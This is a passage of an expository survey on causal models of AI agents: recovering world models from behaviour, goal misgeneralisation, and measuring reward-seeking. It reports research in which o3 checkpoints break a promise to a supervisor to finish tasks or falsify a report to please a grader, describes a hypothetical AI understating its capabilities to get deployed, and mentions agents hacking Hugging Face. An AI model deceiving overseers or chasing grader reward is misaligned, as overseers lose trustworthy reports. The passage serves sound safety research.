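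Suppose a lending system's utility is 1 when a borrower repays, and 70% of borrowers from one group do. The system's model could predict that none of these borrowers would have repaid if they had belonged to the other group, or that all of them would have. The counterfactual expected utility minus the actual one could therefore be anything from −0.7 to 0.3. Because such a range always has a width of 1 and includes 0, the analyst can never show that the decisions are unfair, or close to fair, according to the system's model.

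Behaviour can reveal more about harm. A decision harms a person if they would have been better off under a default decision. In the medical example, treatment B works for 60% of patients in training and A works for 40%. From these rates alone, the AI could believe that prescribing B instead of A harms nobody, because B works for everyone A would have helped. It could also believe the treatments work for entirely different people, so that prescribing B harms 40% of patients. The analyst can conclude that the AI puts the share of patients harmed between 0 and 40%.

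Dawid raised a similar problem for counterfactuals about individual cases, which no experiment can settle. The results concern the agent's beliefs about such cases. An analyst can still measure how often a lender rejects applicants from each group.

### Recovering a diagram from choices

A richer record of choices could identify the agent's model. In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) suppose that an observer knows a decision maker's preferences between interventions. If these preferences satisfy certain axioms, the observer can construct a causal model, probabilities for the background factors and a utility function that account for them. The paper also establishes when the causal model is unique. *Subjective Causality in Choice* (2021) addresses how to identify a person's causal graph from choices that vary at random.

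In the medical example, asking the AI which treatment it prefers when the second drug fixes blood pressure at 1 would be enough. If it answers A, it does not have model 1. But the training record contains no such choice, and a developer may not think to ask about every change that could matter.

Even a complete description of the agent's policy may not be enough to recover an accurate model of the environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that a model recovered from a policy can account for the agent's behaviour and still misrepresent the environment. The main difficulty is often in rare events and in states that the agent must pass through to reach others.

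Identification is even harder if the agent's goal is also unknown, because the same behaviour fits many combinations of a goal and a world model, as Levine explains. Suppose the party host stays indoors, which has a utility of 50. The host might think that the chance of sun is 0.4 and value a sunny outdoor party at 100, so that going outdoors has an expected utility of 40. The host might instead think that the chance is 0.8 and value the party at only 60, which gives an expected utility of 48. Staying indoors is better in both cases. Giving the host a reliable forecast would not show which case is true, since in both the host would go outdoors if it predicted sun and stay indoors if it predicted rain.

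### Several agents with different diagrams

When agents interact, each one's choice can depend on what it thinks the others believe. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs) to agents that disagree about the game they are playing.

In one example, a person decides whether to deploy an AI system that has high capabilities with probability 0.1 and low with probability 0.9. The system reports its capabilities, and gets 1 if the person deploys it and −1 otherwise. The person can see its true capabilities and is testing its honesty. Deploying an honest system is worth 1 to the person, deploying a dishonest one is worth −5, and not deploying is worth 0.

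The system believes that this is a test for dangerous capabilities. In its diagram, the person sees only the report, gains 1 from deploying a system with low capabilities and loses 5 from deploying one with high capabilities. If the system always reports low capabilities, the report carries no information about its actual capabilities, and deployment has an expected value to the person of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. The system therefore expects the person to deploy it. In reality, a highly capable system that reports low capabilities is caught and not deployed, so it would have done better to tell the truth. An analyst using only the objective diagram would predict that it does tell the truth.

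An *incomplete information* MAID represents this with a set of subjective models. Each contains a diagram and, for every agent, a probability distribution over the models in the set. One of them is the objective model, although Foxabbott and colleagues note that it may just be what the outside modeller believes. This case needs only two models, the objective one and a mistaken one. In the objective model, the person is certain of the objective model, while the system is certain of the mistaken one. In the mistaken model, both are certain of the mistaken model. The two models therefore specify the agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs to any depth, such as what the system thinks the person thinks the system believes.

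Most work on games of this kind assumes that the players started with the same prior and then received different information. That is impossible in this example, because a shared prior would have to give the objective model a probability of 0, as the system does, but the person is certain of that model.

Foxabbott and colleagues prove that finite games of this kind have a Nash equilibrium if no agent forgets anything, but they consider the equilibrium a poor guide to behaviour. It must specify what the person would do in the game that the system believes it is playing. The person knows that this game is not real, so the person expects to lose nothing by choosing at random in it. But the system believes that the game is real and that the person knows it is, so it has no reason to expect random choices.

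The proposed procedure starts from the innermost beliefs and works outwards. Suppose the system thinks that the person expects an honest report. The person it imagines would then deploy only systems that report low capabilities, so the system always reports low capabilities. The real person anticipates this, checks the true capabilities and deploys the system only if the report is honest. The system expects a utility of 1 but averages 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. The procedure gives a plausible answer, but the analyst has to decide how many layers of belief to include and what the innermost one contains.

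### Looking inside the system

Training behaviour could not distinguish the two medical models, so an analyst might look for the difference inside the system. A *probe* is a simple function that predicts some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, from a neural network's internal activity. Levine cautions that a probe may find activity that is only correlated with the property. *Activation patching* tests whether the network uses that activity by replacing part of it with the values it has on a different input and checking whether the behaviour changes.

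Such interventions sometimes work well. Levine describes a finding by Arditi and colleagues that, in several public chat models, a single direction in the model's internal activity both predicts and controls whether it refuses a request. Researchers also use *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into components that are often easier to interpret. It is less clear whether the network itself uses these components or they are just a convenient description.

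The text a system writes while reasoning is another source of evidence. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and the researchers investigating the hack relied on transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to do it. But Levine notes that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

Even a successful patch might not settle the medical question. If a researcher made the network represent a patient's blood pressure as 1, the network might treat this as an ordinary observation. Among patients who naturally have a blood pressure of 1, B works better in both models. The researcher would need to find how the network represents a blood pressure that a drug has fixed. A network that was never trained on such patients might have no such representation.

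The system's internal variables may also differ from the modeller's, though *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that they match. Levine describes work by Wentworth and Lorell on the conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have hidden variables that can be translated into each other. Where such conditions fail, the analyst may be unable to tell whether the agent's model contains a particular arrow.

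A more direct remedy for the medical AI would be to include patients taking the second drug in its training. An AI also grounded in that environment would know how often each treatment works for these patients, so the developers could predict its choice without looking inside it. This works only if the developers anticipated the second drug.

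## Whether capable agents must learn the true causal model

Training the medical AI on patients who take the second drug would prepare it for only that change. If an agent had to do well in enough different environments, perhaps it could succeed only by learning the true causal model. An analyst could then predict its behavior from a diagram of the world without finding out what it believes.

In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Despite the title, their theorem shows only that some optimal regulator is a deterministic function of the system's state. That function could be trivial, such as taking the same action in every state. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) used causal influence diagrams to prove a more precise result.

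### Doing well after every change

Richens and Everitt measure an agent's performance by its *regret*, the expected utility it loses compared with the best policy for the same environment. The party host who goes outdoors when the chance of sun is 0.4 has an expected utility of 40 instead of 50, so the regret is 10.

An analyst can change the environment with *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Guaranteeing sun is a local intervention, and so is swapping sun and rain. Making the air pressure depend on the weather is not local, and would create a cycle if the pressure already affected the weather. The analyst can specify local interventions without knowing the causal graph. The analyst can also mix them, carrying out one with probability $q$ and another with probability $1 - q$, and can hide some of the agent's observations.

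The agent knows what has changed but gets no practice in the new environment. For example, a doctor might move to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor must make good decisions there without first trying out random prescriptions.

Now suppose an analyst knows which variables matter, the utility function, and an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions. For almost all CIDs that meet two assumptions, the analyst can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of every variable upstream of the utility, even those the agent never observes. The assumptions are:

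- The decision does not affect any variable upstream of the utility.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities of the chance variables. If a party on the porch were best in any weather, the host's choices would reveal nothing about the weather.

"Almost all" means that exceptions require an exact coincidence in the probabilities or utilities. For example, a variable might affect how much the utility varies but not its average. An optimal agent has no reason to respond to such a variable, so its behaviour cannot reveal the variable.

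### Finding where the choice flips

The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose an analyst knows the party host's utilities but not the chance of sun, $p$. The analyst tells the host that a wizard will leave the weather alone with probability $q$ and otherwise guarantee sun. An outdoor party is then worth $100(1 - q(1-p))$, and an indoor one is still worth 50. The host goes outdoors when $q$ is 0 and stays indoors when $q$ is 1. The two locations are equally good at

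$$q^* = \frac{0.5}{1-p}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - \frac{0.5}{q^*}$$

If the host switches at $q^* = 5/6$, the chance of sun is 0.4. Richens and Everitt's algorithm tries random values of $q$ and estimates $q^*$ as the share of those values for which the host goes outdoors.

The analyst can find causal arrows by repeating the test after other interventions. Suppose the pressure is high on half of all days, and the chance of sun is 0.7 at high pressure and 0.1 at low pressure. When the pressure is high, the host already prefers to be outdoors, so the wizard has to threaten rain instead of promising sun.

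| Pressure | Wizard's alternative | Host switches at | Inferred chance of sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced high | Guaranteed rain | $q$ = 0.71 | 0.7 |
| Forced low | Guaranteed sun | $q$ = 0.56 | 0.1 |
| Left alone | Guaranteed sun | $q$ = 0.83 | 0.4 |

Forcing the pressure changes the chance of sun, so there must be an arrow from Pressure to Weather. If the weather caused the pressure instead, the chance of sun would be 0.4 in all three rows. The last row also shows that pressure is high half the time, since no other share gives an overall 0.4 chance of sun. In a larger graph, the proof continues in this way from the direct causes of the utility to their causes, and so on.

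### Agents that are nearly optimal

A real agent will sometimes make a slightly suboptimal choice. If the host tolerates a regret of up to 2, the switch in the original test could come between $q$ = 0.80 and $q$ = 0.87, so the analyst's estimate of the chance of sun would be between 0.375 and 0.423. With a regret of up to 4, the estimate could be between 0.348 and 0.444, a range about twice as wide. Richens and Everitt prove that in general, when regret is small, the largest possible error in the recovered probabilities grows linearly with regret.

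The recovered graph may also lack arrows whose effects are too weak to distinguish from the agent's mistakes, although every arrow it contains is real. This makes it unreliable for showing that an agent has no incentive, because such an argument depends on arrows being absent.

They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies for any utility function that depends on the modelled variables. So an agent that became robust while pursuing one goal would also have the information it needed to pursue a different one.

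Richens and Everitt tested the recovery method on 1,000 random environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables with two values each. The method had to find which hidden variable caused the other. The simulated agent chose at random whenever the worse option was within its permitted regret. When that regret was 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two options before any intervention, the method still found the right direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than linearly as the permitted regret increased. This is good evidence that the method tolerates mistakes, but the researchers calculated the agents' choices instead of training any agents, so the simulation doesn't show that training produces robust agents.

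### Decisions that change the environment

The first assumption excludes the cases that matter most for instrumental control incentives. Under it, the decision affects nothing upstream of the utility, so the agent can have such an incentive only on the utility itself. The theorem therefore covers the university's grade predictor but not the recommender that gains clicks by changing opinions.

Richens and Everitt made this assumption to simplify the proofs and expected the result to hold without it. In *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) proved that the result extends to agents whose actions affect their environment, such as a factory robot that moves around and transforms products. They also provide an algorithm that recovers the causal model and can use the analyst's prior knowledge, and they demonstrate it in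 single-agent and multi-agent settings. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) also concludes that the assumption is unnecessary, and gives the example of a self-driving car that affects traffic and therefore how other people drive.

This extension matters for cases like the recommender that mistakenly attributes its clicks to polarising posts being interesting. If someone kept a user's opinion moderate, the recommender would still choose the polarising post and get 0.4 clicks instead of 0.6, a regret of 0.2. A recommender whose regret was always below 0.2 therefore could not have this mistaken model.

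An agent with this kind of robustness would have a diagram that matches the true causal one, without imaginary paths such as the effect the firm attributes to its December advertising. The agent would also know every real path through which it could gain by influencing people.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

Some researchers have doubted that intelligent behaviour requires a model. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the world is its own best model, so an agent can simply react to what it observes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) replied in *General agents contain world models* with a theorem about agents that can pursue many goals in one environment. Unlike the 2024 theorem, this one covers agents that act on their environment from the start.

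The environment works like a Markov decision process with finitely many states. The agent can see the current state and can get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible events, such as a robot destroying itself.

A goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer. If the repair is difficult, the robot should look for the engineer, so its choice is evidence about which plan is more likely to work. The *depth* $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance.

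Let $p$ be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues prove that an analyst can use the agent's choices to find an estimate $\hat{p}$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the greatest depth at which the agent meets this standard.

### Reading a probability from a choice of goals

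Suppose a robot tries to open a stiff door, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.7. The analyst lets it choose between two tasks. In one, it presses a blue button and succeeds if the door then opens *at most* $k$ times in ten attempts. In the other, it presses a red button and succeeds if the door opens *more than* $k$ times in ten attempts. The button it presses shows which task it is attempting.

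When $k$ is 6, the blue task succeeds with probability 0.35 and the red one with probability 0.65, so red is the better choice. When $k$ is 7, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so blue is better. The algorithm increases $k$ until the robot switches to blue, then subtracts one half from $k$ and divides by the number of attempts. The estimate is 0.65 with 10 attempts and 0.695 with 100. An analyst can repeat the procedure for every action and state.

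Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, so ten attempts require a depth of 21 and 100 require a depth of 201. For the stiff door, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 0.145 at depth 21 and 0.046 at depth 201. If the robot were only half as successful as the best possible agent, the bound at depth 201 would rise to 0.065. An agent that is competent at long-term goals must therefore have fairly accurate information, even if it often fails.

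The guarantee is much weaker for rare transitions, which may be the ones that matter for safety. If the door had a 0.001 chance of opening, the permitted error at depth 201 would be about 0.003, so a competent robot could treat the door as permanently locked.

The result does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that it may be impossible to infer anything about these probabilities from such an agent's choices. Any choices it makes would be optimal if all actions had the same effects, whatever the probabilities of those effects.

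They tested a simpler version of the algorithm in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 random steps. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 at 500 steps to 0.034 at 10,000. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee, but their average performance was good enough for the algorithm to work.

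For the agents with the most training, increasing the depth from 10 to 200 reduced the average error from 0.066 to 0.031, but going from 200 to 600 made no further difference. The remaining error was probably in the agents' own models. Each agent had learned an explicit model and used it to plan, although the algorithm used only the agent's choices. The experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model the researchers had built into the agent, but it does not test whether an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one.

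### Transition probabilities and causal graphs

The 2025 theorem recovers less than the 2024 one. Transition probabilities describe what is likely to follow each action, but they may not show how variables within the next state affect each other. For example, they could give the probability of each combination of tomorrow's pressure and weather without showing which causes the other.

The same gap affects the analysis of the recommender. Suppose a user's opinion changes and the user clicks in the same time step. The correct model and the mistaken one can give the same probabilities for every combination of opinion and click after each post, so an agent with either model could achieve any goal about posts, opinions and clicks equally well. But only the correct model admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion. If the opinion changed in one step and the click came in the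 next, the transition probabilities would show that clicks depended on the earlier opinion.

Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. They leave open exactly how much causal knowledge pursuing new goals requires.

### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the blue and red tasks and then did its best at the chosen task would have a failure rate of at most one half, and we could learn nothing about the door from its choices.

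The theorem also holds when the agent cannot fully observe the environment, even if every state looks the same to it, because the tasks have no deadline. After pressing a button, the robot can act at random until it has made enough attempts at the door. It needs to know the probability only for its first choice, and it may complete the task without realising it. Cifuentes concedes that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that time pressure might also undermine it.

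Cifuentes also shows that simpler tasks are enough for an agent that does not randomise. Suppose the robot must choose between a task that succeeds if the door opens on each of the next three attempts and one that succeeds if the door fails to open on the next attempt. The probabilities of success are 0.343 and 0.3, so it should choose the first task. If that task required four openings, its probability would be 0.240, and the robot should choose the second. These two choices are enough to show that the door opens with a probability between 0.68 and 0.72. With longer tasks of this kind, the error in the estimate shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log n / n$, which is faster than the original theorem guarantees.

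### Is the model in the agent?

No real agent is robust to every mixture of changes to every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still have some causal knowledge, but their theorem does not specify how much. Bellot and colleagues' work on grounded agents suggests that this knowledge could be too limited to predict the agent's next choice.

The theorem also implies that if an agent has only records of pressure and weather to learn from, and no further assumptions, no training method can make it reliably robust to someone changing the pressure. An agent that was robust in this way would have a correct causal model, but it could not become so without the right data or assumptions. This is why causal reinforcement learning, which *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* surveys, gives agents explicit causal knowledge.

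Another difficulty is that the recovered information may not come from the agent. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor tries different treatments on each new group of patients and observes the results. An analyst could recover the causal graph from the policies the doctor settles on, but the doctor may never have known the graph, because each group supplied the missing facts. The claim that an agent must already have learned a causal model therefore applies only if the agent adapts without retraining.

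Even then, the information in an agent's behaviour may not be stored inside the agent as a model. A table of the host's best location for every mixture would be enough to calculate the chance of sun, even though the table doesn't list that chance. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not show that an agent uses a world model to plan, but they point out that a network's internal activity determines its policy, so the information must be somewhere in that activity. A compact system that makes good choices across a huge range of tasks probably calculates them from something like a model, but neither theorem proves this.

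The algorithm can also measure what an agent believes, even if the belief is false. If the robot wrongly thought that the door opened 90% of the time, it would switch to the blue button when $k$ reached 9, and the analyst would get an estimate of 0.85. When $k$ was 8, the robot would choose the red task, which has a 15% chance of success, over the blue one, which has an 85% chance. A sufficiently competent robot could not make this mistake. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own model, their algorithm recovers that model with the same error bound. This could help an analyst predict what an agent will do when it is wrong, but it assumes that the agent has a model.

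### Evidence from language models

Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards unlike those in its training data. This is better evidence of an internal model than behaviour alone. But Richens and colleagues use "world model" only for the ability to predict what each action will lead to, which is different from representing the current board.

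*When Do Causal World Models Help Modular LLM Agents* (2026) compares language-model agents that have no world model with agents given records of past events, causal relations inferred from interventions, or the true causal structure. The tasks include calling software functions and acting in text-based simulated environments. The paper cautions against treating results without confidence intervals as precise rankings. This design can show whether causal information helps an agent, but the theorems concern whether an agent that already performs well must have it.

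### Known variables and known goals

The 2024 theorem assumes that the analyst has listed every common cause among the variables. If one is missing, the method may explain the agent's choices with the wrong arrows. The 2025 theorem takes the set of states as given. Neither theorem shows that the agent divides the world into the same variables as the analyst, so a designer might recover a correct graph and still not know which part of the network to inspect or change.

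The 2024 method also requires the utility function. The two hosts in the earlier example stay indoors for different reasons. The first has a forecast of 0.4 and values a sunny outdoor party at 100, while the second has a forecast of 0.8 and values it at 60. If a wizard might guarantee sun, both switch at $q = 5/6$. An analyst who assumed that both had the first host's utilities would therefore conclude that both put the chance of sun at 0.4.

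Another test can distinguish the hosts in this small problem. If the wizard forces either sun or rain, with probabilities the host knows, the host's own forecast no longer matters. The first host will go outdoors when the chance of sun exceeds one half, and the second only when it exceeds five sixths. From these thresholds, the analyst can work out how much each host values a sunny party, then use the original test to find each host's forecast. For a trained system with many variables, the analyst would need a similar way to find the system's goal, which may differ from the objective its designers wrote down.

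## Trained systems whose goals differ from the training objective

Analysts who diagram a trained system usually make the designers' reward the utility node. Training adjusts the system until it scores well on that reward, but many different goals could lead to the same high score. We therefore need to separate the *training incentive*, which is what earns reward during training, from the *learned goal*, which is what the finished system pursues when its situation changes.

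### The training process and the policy it produces

Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat's designers as agents, but not the thermostat. Similarly, they count the process that trains a policy as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer adapts. In their view, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

This suggests two experiments, both of which change what the system's actions lead to. In the first, the experimenter then retrains the system to learn which variables the training process responds to. This can confirm that the designers' reward is the utility node for training. In the second, the experimenter runs the trained system without retraining it, to learn what its existing policy does. Only this second experiment could reveal that the policy has an aim other than that reward.

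### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the second kind of experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent got a reward for reaching the coin. Once the agent had become good at the game, the researchers moved the coin. The agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

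In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. This differs from having a wrong world model. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting a coin could learn to pursue the end of the level instead, and then ignore the coin despite knowing where it is.

The designers could not have foreseen this problem from the usual diagram of the game. Its utility node correctly represents the reward for the coin, but running to the end was also optimal for that reward in every training level, and the diagram does not determine which optimal policy the agent will learn.

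Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the problem much less common. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end misses it in all of them. With a reward of 1 per coin, this agent averages 0.98 per level, compared with 1 for an agent that seeks the coin. Training now rewards seeking the coin more, but only by 0.02 per level, and a short training run might not correct the agent's behaviour over such a small difference.

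An agent's apparent goal can also change during training. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), an agent learned to take the shortest path to a piece of cheese. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes, and otherwise it was equally likely to be anywhere. At first the agent moved up and left with equal probability. Later it reliably headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese on the way if it could. In the third phase it went directly to the cheese. The reward was the same throughout, so a forecast based on it would have been right only about the third phase.

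### Models that adapt without retraining

Language models are harder to fit into Kenton and colleagues' scheme because their weights are usually fixed after training, yet they respond to new information in a conversation. Suppose a language model plays the mouse that has to cross an icy floor to reach some cheese, and the user tells it in the prompt that the ice now sends the mouse the wrong way three times out of four. A capable model would probably reverse its choice without retraining.

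Kenton and colleagues count people as agents because they would usually adapt if suitably informed, and mention ordinary language as an easy way to inform them. It seems inconsistent not to count a language model as an agent if it adapts for the same reason. One could object that the model's policy is a fixed rule for turning prompts into choices, and that the sentence about the ice is just another observation. Whether the policy has changed would then depend on whether the diagram includes a node for the prompt. But the same objection would apply to a person who read the sentence.

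The claim about frozen policies is reasonable for the CoinRun agent but not for capable language models, though its wording allows for exceptions. A diagram of a capable language model in use needs its own utility node, which may differ from the one for training. An experimenter could look for that utility by changing what the model believes about the consequences of its choices and observing how it behaves.

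### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

One possible goal is reward itself. When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often use an automated *grader* to score its outputs. A *reward-seeker* is a model that represents the grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker acts just like a model that shares the developers' aims.

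*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by giving models false beliefs. The researchers trained each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts that described what different parties preferred. These documents never described how AI models behaved, so the models had no behaviour to copy. The researchers used training rather than a prompt because a model might not believe a prompt's description of the grader's wishes, or might recognise it as a test. In one of their examples, a model took a stated grader preference to be a trap and sided with OpenAI's leadership instead.

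Changing only a model's beliefs about the grader gave ambiguous results, because a model that hears that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored one style. It concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style.

The researchers solved this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code, for example, and that users preferred single ones. A second copy learned the reverse. Let $p$ be the share of the first copy's outputs that use double quotation marks, and $q$ the share of the second copy's. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference between their log-odds:

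$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

A positive value means the model agrees with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure sensitive when a feature is already so common or so rare that its rate can change only slightly.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, after training each to please a particular party. The method mostly identified the right party. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

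### What the o3 checkpoints did

The main experiments used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. Højmark and colleagues tested neutral choices of coding style on 14 sets of coding tasks. The latest checkpoint sided with the grader more than the earliest did, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the grader was not one of the two parties, so the later checkpoints probably had not just become more responsive to anything they read.

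The next experiment concerned honesty instead of coding style. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish the job without it. One copy of each checkpoint had learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column applies the formula to these rates.

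| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The first belief made little difference to the late checkpoint, which had broken the promise about as often before it learned anything from the documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty caused the large change. The pattern was the same in a second task, in which a model could falsify a regulatory report.

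This is close to a test that Kenton and colleagues proposed for finding utility nodes, in which an experimenter changes a variable's mechanism and checks whether the decision rule responds. Here the variable is the grader's score, and its mechanism is how the grader evaluates outputs. The main difference is that the documents changed the mechanism only in the model's picture of the world, not in the real grader. Training on the documents also changed the model's weights, so the intervention was less clean than moving cheese in a simulator. For instance, both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises, probably because they made honesty more salient.

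The measure does not distinguish whether the late checkpoint values reward for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal, perhaps by avoiding retraining. Kenton and colleagues' second round of experiments suggests a way to tell these cases apart. A model that sought reward only as a means would stop responding to the grader if it also believed that its scores had no further effects.

### How far the result extends

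Most of these tests involve coding, where developers train models heavily and the grader's criteria are often easy to guess. The task with the regulatory report gives some evidence that the trend extends beyond coding, but Højmark and colleagues limit their claims about reward-seeking to the kinds of task they tried. Within coding, the rise was clear on short Python problems and the task with the promise, but results were mixed on two other sets, possibly because the models recalled the documents less often there. The checkpoints also lacked safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

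The researchers also tested models that had learned to reward-hack. Reward-hacking training increased the average shift towards the grader's preferred style from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. However, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not replicate the effect. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not undermine the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that every model trained with a grader becomes a reward-seeker.

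### Traits that spread without causing reward

Researchers have started to study which traits become more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists developed to describe natural selection. Suppose training reinforces each response in proportion to its reward $r$, and let $z$ be 1 if a response has some trait and 0 if it does not. In this simple case, the change in the share of responses with the trait is

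$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(r, z)}{\bar{r}}$$

where the bars denote averages.

Suppose 20% of a model's responses mention the grader, and 60% of these succeed, compared with 50% of the rest. With a reward of 1 for success, the average reward is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.52 = 0.016, so one step raises the share by 0.016 / 0.52, or about three percentage points. If the success rates stay the same, more than half of responses will mention the grader after eight steps.

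The equation requires only that the trait and the reward be correlated. Mentioning the grader might help the model succeed, or it might just be more common in responses that are better for other reasons. In the first experiment of *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the researchers made a trait correlate with that quality. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative.

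The path criterion for instrumental control incentives can miss traits that spread by hitchhiking. Such a trait can share a cause with the rewarded behavior while having no directed path to the reward. The training diagram then shows no incentive to acquire the trait, even though training spreads it.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues propose a broader framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). The framework quantifies the training pressures on a trait, so that researchers can test arguments about them that have so far been mostly qualitative. One prediction is that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

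*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which a wide enough variety of environments makes reward-seeking dominant by the end of training, even if it starts out very rare. If training consists of 1,000 rounds in a single environment, a habit specific to that environment and a general strategy of seeking reward could each get up to 1,000 rounds of reinforcement. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each specific habit gets at most 10, while reward-seeking can still get 1,000.

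Varying the position of the coin helped because it created levels where running to the end earned no reward. Adding new environments does not create such cases for reward-seeking, because each environment has its own grader, and a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what its grader rewards still gets full marks. More varied training, the standard remedy for goal misgeneralisation, may therefore correct a goal like running to the end while strengthening reward-seeking.

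A model's properties before reinforcement learning also affect what training reinforces. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes how tendencies that are already strong can become stronger during training. Two models that start out different could therefore learn different goals even if they have the same training diagram.

### Measuring goals from behaviour

Another approach is to score how well a proposed goal explains what a system does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues define *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) for causal influence diagrams. For a policy $\pi$ with one decision $D$ among $n$ options, and a proposed utility function $U$, it is

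$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Each policy in the set $\Pi_U$ is as random as possible for the expected utility it achieves. The formula therefore measures how much better we can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues $U$, with some degree of competence, than by assuming it chooses at random.

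Consider a much simpler version of CoinRun, in which an agent sees a coin and goes left or right. With logarithms to base 2, the highest possible score is 1 bit. An agent that goes to the coin 90% of the time scores

$$0.9 \log_2 0.9 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1 + 1 \approx 0.53$$

for the goal of getting the coin. The table compares two agents on two possible goals.

| Agent and environment | Goal: get the coin | Goal: go right |
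|---|---|---|
| Always goes right, coin always on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes to the coin, coin always on the right | 1 | 1 |
| Always goes right, coin on a random side | 0 | 1 |
| Always goes to the coin, coin on a random side | 1 | 0 |

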